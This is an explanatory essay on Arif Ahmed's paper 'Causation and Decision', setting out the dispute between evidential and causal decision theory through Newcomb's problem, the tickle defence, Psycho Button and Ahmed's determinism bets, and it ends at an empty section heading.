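# Arif Ahmed's "Causation and Decision" and the case against causal notions in rational choice

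## What is the dispute about causation in rational choice, and where does Ahmed's paper enter it?

"Causation and Decision" is a 2010 paper by Arif Ahmed, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge. Its subject is decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when she does not know how things will turn out. Philosophers in this field have disagreed for more than fifty years over whether she needs beliefs about what causes what. Most think she does, because she should pick the act that will probably bring about what she wants. Ahmed has spent much of his career defending the minority view that she only needs to know what each act would be evidence for.

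### Two rules for choosing

Both sides use the concepts of credence and utility. Credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by a probability. Both sides agree that the best act is the one with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about which probability to use.

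The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she would rather have had a free evening, so she doesn't study. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. Passing depends on studying in two senses: studying is evidence that she will pass, and it also helps cause her to pass. Either kind of dependence is enough to defeat her argument.

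One repair is to let the weights vary with the act. Say the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing has a utility of 1 without the fun and 5 with it, and failing has a utility of −8 without the fun and −2 with it. The expected utility of studying is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

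That repair is the rule of evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. In symbols, the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × V(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, V(O) is the utility of O, and P(O | A) is your credence in O on the supposition that you do A. The formula contains no mention of causes.

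Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act you expect to bring about the best results. Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave it a classic form that differs from the evidential rule in a single term:

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

The box-arrow stands for "if I were to do A, O would come about", and you weight each outcome by your credence in that conditional. You assess the conditional by holding the actual past fixed and asking what would follow from the act. Philosophers call this a non-backtracking counterfactual because it rules out reasoning from a different act back to a different past.

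*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates two ways of supposing something with the example of Nazi Germany's failed attempt to build nuclear weapons. If Germany had succeeded in 1944, Hitler would probably have used them. But if Germany really did have the weapons in 1944, unknown to us, we conclude that something prevented their use, perhaps sabotage, because we know that Hitler never used any. CDT relies on the first way of supposing and EDT on the second.

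(There are other versions of CDT. David Lewis's divides the possibilities into hypotheses about what depends causally on what, and weights each by your present credence in it, whichever act you are considering. The versions agree about the cases below.)

Fusco points out in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* that once you have done A and updated your beliefs on having done it, your credence that A would lead to O matches your earlier P(O | A). So the dispute is about which of the two weights to use while you are still deciding.

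### Newcomb's problem

The two rules usually pick the same act. In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which they pick different acts, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor forecast your choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Whichever way people choose, 99% of the forecasts are right. You know all of this, and you care only about money, so each dollar counts for one unit of utility.

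| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For EDT the weights are your credences given each act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Taking one box wins easily under evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory (CDT) needs only one credence for its calculation, which is your confidence p, as you stand there, that the million is in the opaque box. Taking the transparent box as well would not remove the million, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, and so whatever the predictor forecast.

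You can reach CDT's verdict without any arithmetic. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world, and the table shows that taking both boxes dominates taking one. The student's bad argument against studying also relied on dominance. Causalists answer that dominance reasoning is sound when your act has no influence on which state obtains. Studying influences the result of an exam, but nothing you do today influences what the predictor did yesterday. Evidentialists instead require that your act not be evidence about which state obtains. Newcomb's problem violates this condition, as the exam does, because your choice is evidence about what the predictor did.

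Causalists defend taking both boxes with an argument that goes back to Nozick. Imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to do well. Whether the box is empty or holds the million, she hopes you will take both. You already know what she would advise, so why not act on it? Brian Skyrms noticed another case that seems awkward for EDT. Suppose the predictor threatens to show you the contents unless you pay $100,000. Once you had seen them, your choice would be no further evidence about them, so you would take both boxes. A reliable predictor would probably have foreseen that, which leaves you expecting about $11,000. If you pay to stay ignorant and then take one box, you can expect $890,000, so under EDT you should pay.

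Evidentialists and causalists have not persuaded each other about Newcomb's problem. Evidentialists point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000. The causalist reply in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* is that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by upgrading. On this view, the one-boxers had a better pair of options and passed up $1,000.

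### Chocolate and migraine

The standoff over Newcomb's problem is one reason causalists often prefer a medical example. Huw Price, who himself defends EDT, supplied one that *Egan and Agents* takes up. Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. He learns that a pre-migrainous bodily state first makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, and that chocolate itself does not cause migraines. Should Coco give up chocolate?

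*Egan and Agents* assigns a migraine a value of −100 and the pleasure of chocolate a value of 1. Coco is 90% confident that he is in the pre-migrainous state if he eats and 20% confident if he abstains, and the state always leads to migraine. The evidential rule values eating at 0.9 × (−99) + 0.1 × 1 = −89 and abstaining at 0.2 × (−100) = −20, so it seems he should abstain. CDT instead uses his present credence that he is in the state, which the example sets at 25%. Eating is then worth −24 and abstaining −25. Whatever his credence, eating comes out ahead by 1, the value of the chocolate.

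The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the bodily state in place of the predictor's forecast, but it is more damaging to EDT for two reasons. First, people disagree about how many boxes to take, and an evidentialist can comfortably take one, but hardly anyone thinks that Coco should go without chocolate. Second, those who abstain have fewer migraines on average, just as those who take one box have more money, but here the statistic tempts nobody. Lewis's jibe that EDT amounts to "the ostrich's useless policy of managing the news" is convincing here, though it may not be when a million dollars is at stake.

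The other reason is that common causes are more realistic than a near-infallible predictor. One can dismiss the predictor as science fiction and perhaps distrust any intuition about it. But in the 1950s tobacco companies suggested that a gene caused both the desire to smoke and lung cancer. They were wrong, but a smoker who believed them would have faced Coco's choice. If EDT implies that this smoker should have quit, it seems to treat a symptom as a cause in a decision people actually faced.

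Defenders of EDT use the tickle defence to dispute that it has this consequence. They argue that Coco can feel his own craving, and that once he has taken it into account, eating the chocolate gives him no further evidence about his condition.

### Causalism, and two complaints against it

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed (2014) uses "causalism" for the doctrine that rational choice must consider what causes what, not only what is evidence for what. Causal decision theory (CDT) is an attempt to turn that doctrine into a rule. It rests on the natural thought that a good decision, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". Weirich (2015), in a review of Ahmed's book, frames the choice as one between the efficacious option and the auspicious one.

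There are two different complaints to make about causalism, and they are easy to confuse. The first is that CDT gives wrong advice. Ahmed made this complaint in *Causal Decision Theory Is False* (2010), a manuscript from the same year as "Causation and Decision". The manuscript describes a case in which the causal rule favours a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win.

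The other complaint is that causal notions have no place in the foundations of rational choice, and that we can state and justify the right advice, whatever it is, without them. Someone can make this complaint and still accept that causes exist. The preface to *Evidence, Decision and Causality* opens with "Causality is a pointless superstition", but Ahmed goes on to say that the book is about the "pointless" part. He takes causal relations for granted and asks whether beliefs about them play any special role in decision. Many philosophers have thought that they must, because someone who has to act needs more than the correlations that might be enough for an onlooker. Ahmed (2013) flatly rejected that idea in *Causal Decision Theory and the agent's perspective*, a talk at Monash University.

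You can accept either complaint without the other. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment agrees that Ahmed's examples count in favour of EDT. He gives up standard CDT but keeps causation, because in his own theory you evaluate an act by holding fixed the facts that your decision does not causally affect. Conversely, if the tickle defence worked everywhere and the two rules never disagreed, there would be nothing wrong with CDT's advice, but its causal machinery would be unnecessary.

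Even defenders of CDT disagree about how much causation it needs. Schwarz, in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, sides with CDT but shares Ahmed's distrust of causation as a fundamental part of the world. His preferred formulation uses only claims about what would be the case if you chose each option, and he doubts that a finished account of "would" will mention causes. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, reports that the earliest versions of CDT were stated largely in terms of counterfactuals, with very little about causation. Brian Hedden has argued that counterfactual decision theory is distinct from CDT and better, but Gallow disputes this.

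One reason to leave causes out of the theory is that causation is hard to define. A is evidentially independent of B if learning B would not change your credence in A. No definition of causal influence is as widely accepted, and Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy. Schwarz grants that EDT is conceptually simpler and counts this in its favour, but the advantage is modest and would not outweigh bad advice to Coco.

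### The paper among Ahmed's works

Ahmed's first article on the subject, "Evidential Decision Theory and medical Newcomb problems" (*British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 2005), dealt with cases like Coco's. He then wrote "Agency and Causation", a chapter in a 2007 volume on causation and physics edited by Price and Richard Corry. "Causation and Decision" appeared in 2010 in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, volume 110, pages 111 to 131. It is a forerunner of his 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, rather than a draft chapter of it. Ahmed does not include it among the earlier papers that the book's preface lists as sources of reused material, although he does thank an audience at the Aristotelian Society for hearing some of what went into the book.

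"Causation and Decision" directly criticises sophisticated versions of the tickle defence of EDT, the theory Ahmed himself favours. These versions hold that once you know your motives, your act gives you no further evidence about anything it does not causally affect, so EDT and CDT give the same advice. Ahmed objects that this agreement leads to decision instability, in which leaning towards an act gives you evidence that another act is better, even where the right choice is obvious. He concludes that we need a broader view of what a person controls, on which an ordinary deliberator should sometimes see herself as choosing part of the past as well as the future.

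## Can self-knowledge make evidential and causal advice agree?

### From cravings to self-knowledge

The tickle defence assumes that the pre-migrainous state leads Coco to eat chocolate only by giving him a craving, which he can feel. Suppose that the craving alone makes him 90% confident that he is in the state. His confidence that he is in the state should then be 90% whether he eats or abstains. For EDT, eating is still worth −89, but abstaining is now worth 0.9 × (−100) = −90, so he should eat under both EDT and CDT. If he feels no craving and is only 5% confident, eating is still better by 1, at −4 against −5.

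A fact screens off two others from each other if, once you know it, neither is evidence for the other. Coco's craving screens off his eating from his condition. The tickle defence is named after an imaginary signal that screens off your choice from what is in the box in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes it as a tickle in your left little finger, which you feel only if the predictor has put the million in the box. If you feel it, you know the million is there whichever boxes you take, so you should take both under either rule.

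Real choosers rarely get such a signal. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational person can always use knowledge of her own beliefs and desires instead. A full description of these beliefs and desires is called a "metatickle". Khan (2023) states the argument in symbols in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let C be a background cause such as a gene, S the state it leads to, A the act, and T the metatickle.

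1. C can affect what a rational person does only by affecting her beliefs and desires, because those are what she acts on.
2. So once we take T into account, C makes no difference to how likely she is to do A: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
3. Evidence runs both ways. Given T, then, her doing A is no evidence of C: P(C | T & A) = P(C | T & not-A).
4. A was evidence of S only because it was evidence of C, so P(S | T & A) = P(S | T).
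5. She knows T. Her credence in S is therefore the same for every act, and EDT gives the same advice as CDT.

Eells also had to assume that C does not work by changing which decision rule she follows. He thought her training and general make-up would outweigh any such influence.

Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of EDT, reached the same conclusion without mentioning common causes. He argued in 1981 that you act on the credences you have at the end of deliberation, not the ones you started with. By then you practically know what you are going to do, so you learn little from doing it. Jeffrey therefore proposed that you choose the act you expect to judge best once you have decided, a view called ratificationism.

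The simple defence works only when the agent has something like a craving that they can notice. Eells and Jeffrey wanted an argument that also covered Newcomb's problem, and in "Causation and Decision" Ahmed objects to what an evidentialist has to give up to get one.

### The cost of agreeing with CDT

Plain EDT gives steady advice. Solomon points out in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that the credences it uses are conditional on each act, so they already allow for what you would learn by choosing it. Ahmed objects that an evidentialist who adopts the sophisticated tickle defence loses this advantage.

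Psycho Button, a case the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007, shows how this happens. You can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. You would like them dead, unless you are one yourself. You are confident that you aren't, but you think hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it would not turn you into one. The payoffs below are those in Schwarz's *CDT for reflective agents*.

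| | You are a psychopath | You are not |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that your credence that you are a psychopath is 0.9 if you press and 0.05 if you do not. Under plain EDT, pressing has a value of 0.9 × (−90) + 0.1 × 10 = −80 and doing nothing has a value of 0, so you should not press. Most people who hear the case agree.

For CDT, let c be your present credence that you are a psychopath. Pressing is worth 10 − 100c, which is positive only while c is below 0.1. But c depends on how likely you think you are to press:

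| Your credence that you will press | Your credence that you are a psychopath | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5 |
| 5.9% | 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 47.5% | −37.5 |
| 100% | 90% | −80 |

If you are sure you won't press, pressing looks like a good idea. But as soon as you become inclined to press, it looks like a terrible idea, and you become less inclined to do it.

An evidentialist who relies on the tickle defence is in the same position. Her inclination to press the button is one of the motives she knows about. Once she has taken it into account, she has a single credence that she is a psychopath and applies it to both acts, just as a causalist would. She still has evidence that she is a psychopath, but it now comes from wanting to press rather than from pressing, so she has it before she acts.

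How much this should worry her depends on why she wanted the tickle defence. If she thinks she obviously shouldn't press the button, plain EDT already gave her the right answer, and adding the defence loses it. But Eells agreed with causalists about Newcomb's problem from the start. He could say that if CDT is unstable here, a theory that agrees with CDT should be unstable too.

### Is instability a fault?

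Some causalists deny that CDT gives bad advice about the button. James Joyce defended CDT in "Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory" (2012). On his view, Huttegger explains, a choice is fully rational only if you make it with all the information you can get, including information about your own leanings. So it isn't rational to press the button just because you began 5% confident that you would. You have to keep revising your credences until further thought yields nothing new, which in this example happens when you are 5.9% confident that you will press. Pressing and not pressing are then both worth 0, and you may do either.

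This answers the charge that CDT requires you to press, but it won't satisfy people who think pressing is plainly wrong, because pressing is still permissible on Joyce's view.

Schwarz takes a similar line. He treats pressing as a sure sign of psychopathy and not pressing as a sure sign of its absence, which puts the resting point at 10%. He thinks CDT recommends a state of indecision in such a case, rather than an act. Ahmed had already objected to Frank Arntzenius's version of this idea, asking how you can be 90% confident that you will do nothing if you are indifferent between doing nothing and pressing. To Ahmed, this sounded as if you had stopped being an agent and were waiting to see what happens. Schwarz replies that a donkey between two equally good stacks of hay can resolve to eat from one of them, and so be confident that it will, while still being indifferent between them.

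The donkey is not a close parallel, however. It becomes confident by making up its mind, and its choice still looks as good as the alternative. But as soon as you make up your mind to leave the button alone, pressing it looks better. Schwarz's other answer is that some process below conscious reasoning picks the act for you. He describes this as a kind of "reduced agency", which concedes a good part of Ahmed's point. Some allies of the causalists also criticize Arntzenius's approach. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that it often depends on a mistake in calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's approach.

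### Ahmed's defence of pressing the button

Ahmed, though a critic of CDT, defends it against Psycho Button. *Smokers and psychos* (2010) argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases do not refute CDT, Egan's cases do not either, and that Egan's cases add nothing to any existing argument against it. *Push the Button* (2012) goes further, arguing that anyone who refuses to press must accept intransitive preferences elsewhere (preferring X to Y and Y to Z, but not X to Z). Ahmed considers this untenable and concludes that CDT survives the example.

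The 2014 book contains an argument of this kind, which Schwarz reconstructs. Button A is Egan's button. Button B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it is no sign that you are one, and it costs a small fee. If your only options are B and doing nothing, you should press B, since you are probably not a psychopath. If your only options are A and B, a causalist has to choose A, which does the same thing for free. Since A is better than B and B is better than doing nothing, surely A is better than doing nothing, so you should press Egan's button after all.

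Schwarz answers that the value of A depends on which other options you have. If you must press either A or B, as a causalist you know that you will press A, so you should be confident that you are a psychopath and expect about −90 from it. If you can do nothing instead, you will be undecided and A will be worth 0. This seems right if your credences should respond to what you are inclined to do. It is less convincing against someone who holds those credences fixed and asks which option is best given them.

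Ahmed may be consistent in holding that CDT survives the button case but an evidentialist who agrees with CDT does not. He defends CDT only against this example and rejects it on other grounds, so he can hardly recommend that evidentialists imitate it. The two positions also differ in what they require of you. Ahmed reads standard CDT as simply recommending that you press, given your initial confidence that you are not a psychopath. Its basic rule doesn't oblige you to revise that confidence as you deliberate. The tickle defence does, because it works only if you take your own motives into account.

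His two positions are therefore compatible, but together they make Psycho Button a poor example for the objection in "Causation and Decision". Ahmed needs a case where the right act is obvious, and anyone persuaded by *Push the Button* won't think it obvious that you should leave the button alone.

### Can deliberation do what Eells and Jeffrey wanted?

Eells and Jeffrey assumed that careful deliberation ends with the act screened off. In 1982 Brian Skyrms checked this by modelling deliberation as a gradual process. In his model, which Huttegger sets out, you become more confident that you will do whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. Skyrms also assumed, following Eells and Jeffrey, that your act provides less and less evidence as you become certain what you will do.

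In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, EDT favours taking one box only if doing so would raise your credence that the million is there by more than 0.001 compared with taking both, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 you would give up. If you start out undecided, the difference in credence is far larger than that, so you lean towards one box. The difference shrinks as you become surer that you will take one box. When it reaches 0.001, the two acts look equally good and you stop, because if you became any surer, taking both would look better and you would drift back. You are then nearly sure to take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". You end up certain of taking both only if you were close to certain of it at the outset.

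Nearly thirty years before Ahmed's paper, Skyrms had found that evidential and causal advice can disagree in the case Eells and Jeffrey most wanted to settle. Eells replied in 1984 by adding to his account a person's sense of urgency about reaching a decision. Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of EDT, and that Eells had therefore invented a new theory.

Huttegger's own repair is a model in which the gap shrinks as you learn about your motives, however undecided you still are about the boxes. You may lean towards one box at first, but you keep deliberating even when the two acts look equally good. Once the gap falls below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and you end up certain that you will take both. This happens on almost any assumption about how fast the learning and the deliberation run, as long as the gap eventually closes.

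Self-knowledge may not make the two agree. Huttegger accepts that if you think the predictor knows more about how you make decisions than you can discover by reflection, your act will still be evidence of what was predicted, and you may end up taking one box. He regards this situation as defective, because something besides your beliefs, desires and decision rule is influencing what you do. An evidentialist could fairly reply that Newcomb's problem is usually like this, since nothing in the story makes the predictor less than 99% accurate about people who think hard.

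Khan shows that the model has more trouble when neither act dominates. In Death in Damascus, Death has already written down the city where he will be tomorrow, and he is very good at predicting where you will be. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. If he finds you, you die. Survival is worth 10 and death 0, and fleeing lowers either value by 1.

Let s be your credence that Death will be in Aleppo if you stay, and f your credence that he will be there if you flee. Staying is worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so fleeing is better only if s + f is less than 0.9. If Death is right 99% of the time, s is 0.01 and f is 0.99. Under plain EDT, staying is then worth 0.1 and fleeing −0.9, so you should stay. A causalist who deliberates as Joyce recommends ends up undecided, with a probability of fleeing slightly below one half.

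Huttegger's process brings s and f together. Khan argues that the most natural way to do this is to move them toward each other by the same amount, but then their sum never changes. If the sum starts above 0.9, you become certain that you will stay, and if it starts below 0.9, you become certain that you will flee, so deliberation only confirms whatever your initial credences favoured. If s and f move by different amounts, you can reach Joyce's answer, but only if the processes in the model run at exactly the right relative speeds. Closing the gap between the two credences settles the advice in Newcomb's problem, where it depends on their difference, but not in Death in Damascus, where it depends on their sum.

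Khan says that Psycho Button has a similar structure, and the invented numbers above support this. Your credences that you are a psychopath start at 0.9 if you press and 0.05 if you don't. If they meet halfway, at 0.475, you should do nothing. If the higher one falls much more than the lower one rises, they might meet at 0.06, and pressing is then worth 4. Huttegger's conditions allow both outcomes, so his model can give the answer most people want, but only if one chooses the path with that answer in mind.

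An older paper, *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, makes the general point with a more everyday example. You want popcorn but are nearly sure that the cinema has sold out. You also believe that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast to notice, when and only when there is some left, and that you are very suggestible. Going to buy some would then be evidence that some is left. Screening off removes that evidence, but it guarantees the right choice only where one act dominates. Neither does here, so whether to get up still depends on how likely you think it is that there is popcorn.

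### The tickle defence in Ahmed's 2014 book

Ahmed criticised the sophisticated tickle defence in 2010, but four years later, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he endorsed a tickle defence for medical cases, as Schwarz reports in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*. The two positions are consistent, because the instability he had complained of doesn't arise in Coco's case. Eating the chocolate is better for Coco whether or not he is in the pre-migrainous state, so once his craving has screened off the act from that state, nothing more he learns about himself can reverse the advice.

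The medical version still needs defending against a case from Bas van Fraassen, who imagined a gene that acts after you have formed your intention, by affecting whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Introspection would not reveal that. Ahmed replies that in such a case you are really choosing whether to try to smoke, not whether to smoke, and trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz agrees with him on this point.

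Schwarz is less convinced that rational people must know their own desires. Ahmed suggests that you could not apply a decision theory without knowing them. But EDT requires only that you choose the act that is best by your actual beliefs and desires, and you might do that reliably without being able to say what they are. David Lewis made a related complaint in 1981. He granted that Newcomb problems cannot arise for a fully rational person, if full rationality includes complete self-knowledge, but thought decision theory should also be useful to the rest of us. Huttegger replies that this complaint applies to CDT as well, since few people can weigh every causal hypothesis that bears on a choice.

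Ahmed also has an argument that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose EDT advises you not to smoke, because smoking would be a sign of a gene for cancer. Suppose also that you know this, and know that if you refrain, it will be for this reason. From refraining, you would then learn only that you are the kind of person who follows EDT, which has nothing to do with your genes. So refraining is not good news, and EDT has no reason to advise it, which contradicts the first supposition.

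Schwarz responds with a case in which you don't know whether smoking would be bad news. You believe that the gene gives people a desire to smoke so strong that they would accept cancer for it. You don't have the gene, but you can't tell this by looking inward. Everyone with the gene smokes, so if you refrain, you can be confident you don't have it. EDT therefore tells you to refrain, which Schwarz thinks is clearly bad advice. He admits he isn't fully certain the case is coherent. It is also somewhat removed from ordinary life, because it requires an overwhelming desire that the person who has it can't detect.

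Ahmed's argument about smoking does not carry over to Newcomb's problem. There, the predictor may have found out that you follow EDT. Eells had to assume that background causes do not affect choices through a person's decision rule, and that assumption fails when the predictor studies how people make decisions. Ahmed can therefore agree with causalists about Coco and still take one box.

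## Should a deliberator sometimes treat the past as hers to choose?

### A wider notion of control

Plain EDT avoids the instability that Ahmed objects to by letting your credence vary with the act. But what entitles you to vary your credence in something that is already the case, when your act makes no difference to it?

The positive conclusion of "Causation and Decision" is that an ordinary deliberator should sometimes count the past as subject to her present choice.

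Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is never wrong. Then you will take one box only if the million is already in it, and you know this. On the wider view, deciding to take one box amounts to choosing a whole history, including yesterday's forecast, even though your choice causes only the later part of that history. Causalists say you should regard only that later part as up to you.

Huw Price thinks we should understand causation through agency, and he and Peter Menzies defended a version of this view in 1993. As Ahmed summarises it, B depends causally on A if the correlation between them survives the assumption that a free agent can directly manipulate A. In certain quantum experiments, a particle's earlier state is correlated with a detector's later setting, even if the experimenter chooses the setting freely. On the agency view, the later setting therefore influences the earlier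 state.

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, starts from Newcomb problems and argues for a modest subjectivism about causation. He models this on David Lewis's suggestion that perhaps only a subjectivist can understand objective chance. Ahmed widens what an agent controls but keeps the everyday concept of a cause, which he cannot do if causation and agency are as closely linked as Price thinks.

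An agency view need not give us much influence over the past. Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, also ties causal relations to evidence, but specifically to the evidence we need when we decide on one thing to achieve another. She uses this to explain why causation runs from past to future.

### Suzie's two bets

In a separate argument, Ahmed's manuscript of the same year, *Causal Decision Theory Is False*, describes someone who seems to lose money by treating the past as beyond her choice. It does not discuss the wider notion of control.

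Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: raise her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2: lower her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Billy then tells her that P is, roughly, the proposition that the past has caused her to take Bet 2. More precisely, P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the actual laws of nature together determine that she will now lower her hand.

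Suzie is a soft determinist. She believes that the past and the laws of nature fix what she will do, and that she is nevertheless free. Ahmed needs "free" only in the weak sense that if Suzie is free, CDT should be able to tell her what to do.

Let c be her credence in P. She cannot affect what happened in 10 million BC, so CDT uses the same c for both bets:

- Bet 1: 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1
- Bet 2: c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

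Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 at every value of c. But if Suzie raises her hand, the past and the laws did not determine that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before choosing, so EDT values Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at 1, and recommends Bet 2.

### The small miracle

CDT can rank a bet that is certain to lose above the alternative because it relies on non-backtracking counterfactuals. Lewis held that when we ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we consider possible worlds that match ours until shortly before the act. In Ahmed's example, Richard Nixon does not press the button on his washing machine. In the nearest worlds where he does, history is the same until a moment beforehand, when a neuron fires that did not fire in ours. If our laws are deterministic, that firing violates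 them, and Lewis called such a violation a small miracle.

Suppose Suzie is going to lower her hand, so that P is true. If she had raised it, the distant past would have been the same and P would still have been true. A small miracle would have moved her hand, and she would have won $10. Under CDT, that $10 counts in favour of Bet 1.

Suzie is certain that no such miracle will happen, so Ahmed redescribes the bets in a way that makes Bet 1 look absurd. Bet 1 wins $10 if the laws of nature are broken in the next five minutes and loses $1 otherwise, while Bet 2 wins $1 if the laws hold.

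Ahmed argues that CDT does not let a causalist cross out the two impossible outcomes, the $10 win and the $10 loss. Before she chooses, Suzie has some credence that P is true. CDT requires her to have the same credence that P would be true if she raised her hand, and it weights the $10 win by that credence.

The case resembles Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, but Ahmed thinks it is stronger evidence against CDT. Many thoughtful people would still take both boxes in that problem, whereas everyone he asked about Suzie, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. The causalists among them insisted that CDT must somehow agree. Causalists also cannot dismiss Suzie's beliefs as science fiction, since plenty of sensible people are soft determinists.

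Ahmed compares CDT's mistake to a careless bet on tennis. An oracle tells you that Roger Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Rafael Nadal, but that Nadal will win all the ones on clay. The next match is on clay, so it would be foolish to back Federer because of the 95%. In the same way, CDT judges Suzie's bets by how they do across a range of nearby possible worlds, even though she knows how they do in the actual one.

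### Two ways of resisting the argument

Someone who accepts the agency view of causation can say that Suzie's act influences the past. Whether P is true then depends causally on what she does with her hand, so CDT recommends Bet 2 after all.

Ahmed thinks this stretches the word "cause" too far. We use the concept of causation to predict and explain things and to trace continuous processes, as well as to control things, so a theory based on control alone is unlikely to capture it. He could accept that a few strange quantum phenomena involve backward causation, but to rescue CDT here, the agency view must imply that under determinism every human act causes all of its own past causes. He admits he cannot prove that this is not causation. Anyone who thinks it is may conclude instead that, if CDT is true, everything we do influences the distant past.

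This concession matters for "Causation and Decision" too. An agency theorist and an evidentialist with a wide notion of control would both tell Suzie to take Bet 2 and say that P is in some sense up to her. They disagree about whether to call this causation, but that makes little difference to Suzie's choice.

The other option is to give up soft determinism. Perhaps Suzie is not free if the past settles what she will do, in which case no decision theory needs to cover her choice. Ahmed objects that evidence for determinism would then be evidence that CDT doesn't apply to people like us, even though a decision theory is meant to help with the decisions we actually face.

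Ahmed also offers a version with chancy laws. Let Q be a proposition about the distant past, and suppose that, given the laws, Suzie should be 20% confident of Q if she takes the first bet and 80% confident if she takes the second.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | wins $3 | loses $1 |
| Second bet | wins $1 | loses $3 |

The first bet is $2 better whether or not Q is true, so CDT recommends it. But on average it loses 20 cents (0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1), while the second gains 20 cents (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). The two theories disagree whenever the larger sum is between $1 and $4.

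This version lacks most of what made the original persuasive, though. Suzie is no longer certain to lose if she takes the bet that CDT recommends, and the past is now only a fairly reliable predictor of her choice. A causalist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can take the first bet for the same reason.

### Is the bet a fair test?

Schwarz suspects that the unanimity about Suzie is due in large part to how Ahmed words the bet. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he discusses later versions of the case, but his objections mostly apply to the manuscript too. In the rough version, P is the proposition that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2. She can make P false by raising her hand, so its truth is arguably within her control, and CDT agrees that she should lower her hand.

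The careful version mentions the "actual" laws, and Schwarz thinks this word invites confusion. A bet that everything is just as it actually is sounds good, because you can't lose it. But philosophers also use "actually" to refer to our world even when they discuss other possible worlds, and in that sense things would not have been as they actually are if you had so much as scratched your nose. Ahmed's manuscript specifies the second sense, but people in a pub may well hear the first.

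Nobody can inspect the world of 10 million BC, so Billy would presumably settle the bet by looking at Suzie's hand. In that case her winnings depend on her hand, which she controls, and CDT again implies that she should lower it.

Schwarz prefers a version with no bookmaker, in which you would very much like the remote past to have determined you to lower your hand, but would also quite enjoy raising it. He has no strong intuition, but if anything he would raise his hand, because this version looks to him like Newcomb's problem. Kment still agrees with Ahmed about the betting version, and thinks that taking Bet 1 is like betting that you are not taking that very bet.

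A case Ahmed published in 2013 is harder for causalists to explain away. You have strong evidence for a deterministic theory L of the laws of nature. You must affirm or deny L, and you want to speak truly. Obviously you should affirm it.

CDT seems to recommend denying L instead. Suppose that L is true and you affirm it. If you had denied it, with the past as it was, a small miracle would have occurred, making L false and your denial true. So whenever affirming L would be truthful, denying it would be truthful too. And if L is false anyway, denying it is better. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines a scientist who has followed this advice trying to justify it to a colleague. She says that she does believe L, but L would have been false if she had affirmed it, so she had no choice but to say something false. Schwarz shares Ahmed's view that the advice is wrong.

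### Letting the past vary instead

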